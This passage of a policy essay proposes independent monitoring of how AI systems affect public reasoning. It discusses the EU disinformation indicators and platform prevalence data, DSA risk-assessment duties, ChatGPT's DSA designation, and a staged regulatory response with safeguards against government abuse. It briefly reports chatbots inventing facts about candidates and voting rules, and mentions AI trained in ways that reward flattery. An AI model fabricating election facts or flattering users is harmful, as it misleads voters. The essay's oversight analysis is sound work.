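A geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, gives more weight to low scores. This is partly why the United Nations has used one for its Human Development Index since 2010. Here it would fall from 80 to about 70, so an agency with an alarm level of 65 would still miss the collapse. An alarm on the lowest of the five scores would catch it, but would also go off whenever any one of them dipped by chance.

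Averaging also assumes that a gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another. In the example, more courteous debate and better-placed trust make up for a legislature that can no longer repeal its mistakes, a trade few people would accept. The index would also have to treat a rise in polarization or diversity as always good or always bad, but the table suggests that it can be either. It would be better to publish five separate scores, each with its own alarm level, and add a rule for combinations.

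### Europe's structural indicators

The European Union has already tried something similar for disinformation. Companies that signed its disinformation code agreed to help develop "structural indicators". *Structural Indicators* describes their purpose as assessing whether the code reduces disinformation on each service and across the EU. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a research network, drafted the first proposal and strengthened it after expert feedback and an early trial (EDMO, 2024). In July 2025, the code became a benchmark for judging whether companies comply with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

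A group of fact-checkers and academics then measured several of these indicators on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025) covers four weeks in the spring of 2025, and its *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) covers October 2025. The researchers searched for posts on the war in Ukraine, climate, health, migration and national politics. For each platform in each country, they drew 500 posts, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views, and fact-checkers labelled them. Prevalence is the percentage of false or misleading posts among all those labelled false or misleading, credible, or unverifiable.

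| Platform | Prevalence, spring 2025 | Prevalence, October 2025 | October 2025, counting borderline and abusive posts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | About 20% | 25.0% | 43.2% |
| Facebook | About 13% | 14.9% | 33.6% |
| YouTube | About 8% | 12.3% | 27.0% |
| X | About 11% | 10.6% | 31.8% |
| Instagram | About 8% | 7.7% | 16.2% |
| LinkedIn | About 2% | 1.0% | 4.1% |

These figures cover five contentious topics, and the researchers chose half of their search terms because those terms were ambiguous or common in misinformation. The figures therefore don't show that a quarter of everything on TikTok is false. Prevalence rose most on TikTok and YouTube, but those two companies gave the researchers access to official data tools for the second round, so part of the rise could come from the new way of collecting posts.

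X illustrates why one number isn't enough. An overseer who tracked only prevalence would have seen little change there, but Science Feedback reports that X's "misinformation premium" rose from about 4 to about 10. This premium compares how many interactions each post gets, relative to follower numbers, for accounts that repeatedly mislead and for credible ones. The first report had put the earlier figure at about 5.

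The second round also counted AI-generated posts, which made up 24% of the false or misleading posts on TikTok and 19% on YouTube. Across all the platforms, only 16.5% of these AI-generated posts carried a visible label.

These measures describe what platforms show people rather than how people reason. For example, about 43% of the misleading posts were about health, including claims that lemon detoxifies the body. EDMO's longer list of indicators includes users' resilience, which is closer to trust calibration, but the project didn't measure it. No alarm level has been set, and nobody has a duty to respond to the results. Science Feedback wants the European Commission to adopt the measures as formal benchmarks, which would do much to turn them into oversight signals.

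In December 2024 the researchers used the DSA's right of access to public data to ask all six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language. Only LinkedIn supplied it. TikTok and YouTube eventually offered tools that search by keyword but can't return a random sample. X refused in January 2025, saying the project didn't qualify under Article 34 of the DSA, and had not answered an appeal by February 2026. No platform shared its records of which accounts earn money. From other evidence, the researchers estimated that 81% of eligible low-credibility channels on YouTube earn money, compared with 90% of high-credibility ones, but they couldn't make an equivalent estimate for four of the six platforms.

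### The duty to assess risks to civic discourse

Article 34, which X cited in its refusal, applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they must assess the systemic risks their services create, including foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and elections. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. Together, these articles are the nearest thing in force to a legal duty to monitor public reasoning, but *civic discourse* has no agreed measure. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* calls the law's list of risks broad and ambiguous.

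Companies have interpreted the duty narrowly. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, examined the assessments that became public in late 2025. It found that platforms mostly blamed outside manipulators and treated civic discourse as a matter of protecting elections. They listed many countermeasures but disclosed no baselines, no measures of the range of content users see and no indicators of polarization, so outsiders cannot tell whether the countermeasures work.

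Officials have not filled the gap. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, published its second annual report on systemic risks in July. Civil society groups told the board that chatbots had invented facts about candidates and voting rules in reply to ordinary questions. However, the board expressly declines to give guidance on compliance or to assess whether any company complies, and it does not yet identify best practices.

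According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), Meta, TikTok and Bing were among the companies that changed how they score risk in the next round of reports, so scores from earlier years can't serve as a baseline. Many auditors also declined to judge matters that regulators were already investigating, as KPMG did with TikTok's protection of minors. An official investigation can therefore reduce what the public learns while it is under way.

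Inquiries can also last a long time. The Commission opened a case against TikTok over the Romanian presidential election in December 2024, and it was still open in October 2026. Dima (2026) reports in *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă în ancheta Comisiei Europene* that a spokesman said that month that every other European election now adds evidence to the case. A response that takes two years would come too late to prevent harm that becomes permanent within one. By late 2026, according to inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*, the Commission had made 20 preliminary findings of a breach and fined three companies. Two were the online shops Temu and AliExpress, and the third was X, which was fined over transparency and misleading verification badges. None of the fines was for damage to civic discourse.

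The Commission has challenged the design of an algorithm on other grounds. In November 2026 it provisionally found that TikTok's feed breaks the law by drawing users into ever more of the same content. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* gives examples such as videos about sadness and body image, and concerns harm to mental health. A similar finding about public debate would need evidence of harm that is much harder to collect.

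Chatbots have only just come under these rules. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. It is the first AI chatbot with that status, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI counts about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU and has until January 2027 to comply. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say it is unsettled how far the duty covers the chat function, which often answers without searching the web. They think it may count as a "related system" that OpenAI must assess. If it doesn't, OpenAI could leave out of its assessment a conversation in which someone asks how to vote and the model answers from its training.

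Researchers vetted by regulators will gain the right to request internal data to study systemic risks, and others will gain the right to use whatever is publicly accessible on the service. Access to public data is much less useful for studying a chatbot than a social network, because almost nothing people say to a chatbot is public.

Rules written specifically for AI focus on what a model can do. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers of the most capable models who sign it to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. It also calls for monitoring after release, which could include population measures, but it doesn't prescribe any of the five discussed here. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, a few months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its own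 framework tracks. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute worked on the large persuasion experiments described earlier, which measured paid participants rather than the public. Sharma's study of Claude conversations came closer to monitoring real use, but it was a research study and didn't set an alarm level.

### Who measures and who responds

Under the DSA, platforms write the first assessment of their own risks and pay the auditors who check it. For AI influence, a statistical office or a group of universities could take the measurements instead, with no power to punish anyone. A levy on large developers could fund the work, with a formula fixing the amount for about seven years so that neither a company nor a minister could cut the budget after an unwelcome result. The basic work needn't be expensive. If an in-person interview costs €200, interviewing a panel of 2,800 people twice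 would cost about €1.1 million.

Developers would have to keep and share a dated record of changes to their models, give access to old versions, and cooperate in running holdouts. The experience with X suggests that a company shouldn't decide which research projects qualify for its data. An independent body should decide and set a deadline for the company to supply the data. A missed deadline should count as an alarm, because otherwise a developer with something to hide would do better by refusing.

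One possible scale of responses looks like this.

| Stage | What triggers it | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck | One measure crosses its alarm level, or a developer withholds data | A second team repeats the measurement by another method within two months | The measuring body |
| Inquiry | Two measures with separate data cross their levels, or one collapses and the recheck confirms it | Auditors test the AI systems in wide use and look for other causes | A regulator, which must open the inquiry |
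| Correction | The inquiry links harmful influence to a particular system | The developer restores the previous version or changes the feature responsible, for up to six months | The regulator, subject to a court |

A collapse in one measure is enough to trigger an inquiry, so good results on the other four cannot average it out. The later stages require more evidence because acting on a false alarm does more damage at those stages. Measurement should continue throughout an inquiry, and outside researchers should remain free to publish, which would avoid the silence that DSA investigations have produced among auditors.

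The regulator would need to order a correction early, because an AI can get harder to withdraw the longer people use it, as happened with GPT-4o.

A developer should be able to ask a court to suspend a correction within days. The legislature should be able to cancel one by a recorded vote, with published reasons. A minister should not be able to do either alone, because ministers have the most to gain from an AI that favours the government. If the regulator ignores an alarm, citizens should be able to ask a court to order the regulator to open the inquiry. These safeguards are weaker if judges and legislators all consult the AI under investigation, so the people reviewing a correction should at least carry out the review without it.

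### Could the agency become a tool of control?

A governing party might face a fast-growing opposition a few months before an election, while polarization rises, opponents insult each other more, and each camp becomes more uniform. The government could point to the column for divisive steering, blame a popular chatbot, and demand that its developer "correct" the answers it gives about the opposition. The readings would look much the same if voters were simply angry, so nobody could refute the government from the indicators alone, and an agency built to protect public debate would have helped those in power suppress it.

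Disputes of this kind have already decided who may hold office. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, which Călin Georgescu had won. Dumitrescu's *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover* reports that Romanian authorities had sent the Commission classified documents about disinformation on TikTok. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, says the Commission has no interest in who wins and only wants the result to reflect the citizens' choice. That may well be true, but voters on the losing side have little reason to trust an official's assurance.

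The usual first reply is to publish everything, including the questions, the data and the alarm levels. That would let the opposition's statisticians check the government's claim and would rule out alarms based on secret evidence. The agency may need to keep some questions secret to prevent gaming, but it can publish them afterwards. Publication works only if someone is free to read the data and complain. Where the government censors the media, a published index might serve mainly as propaganda.

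Separating measurement from enforcement removes one reason to distort the readings, because the people who take them gain no power when an alarm goes off. But a determined government can still pressure a statistical office. From 2007 Argentina's government interfered with the national statistics institute, and the official inflation rate fell far below what independent economists were finding. The economists could show the gap because anyone can collect prices in shops. Public reasoning is harder to measure privately, so outside groups such as Science Feedback's consortium need guaranteed access to data, and funding that the government doesn't control. If they have both, separating measurement from enforcement offers real protection.

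The best reply is to let the agency act only on the AI system. It would have no power over posts, parties, newspapers or individual citizens, whatever the indicators showed. The Commission's finding about TikTok's feed suggests that a regulator can object to a design without ruling on any particular video. But the agency also couldn't act against people who used an AI to manipulate voters, and would have to leave them to electoral law.

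However, the boundary between a system and speech is less clear for a chatbot than for a feed. An order to change how ChatGPT answers questions about immigration changes what millions of people read about immigration. So the law should let the regulator order changes of method, such as removing a training signal that rewards flattery, but forbid it to specify a conclusion on any political question. The law could also require the regulator to show a court, before issuing an order, that it would issue the same one if the AI's slant ran the other way. A government that preferred the old answers could abuse even an order to restore the previous version, so the inquiry has to establish a cause before any correction is ordered, and the correction should expire after six months.

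These limits would make abuse difficult where courts and the press are independent, but would do little where one party controls both. In such a country, the correction stage would be more dangerous than useful, and the government should not have the power to correct what an AI tells its citizens. Universities, including foreign ones, could still interview people and publish the results.
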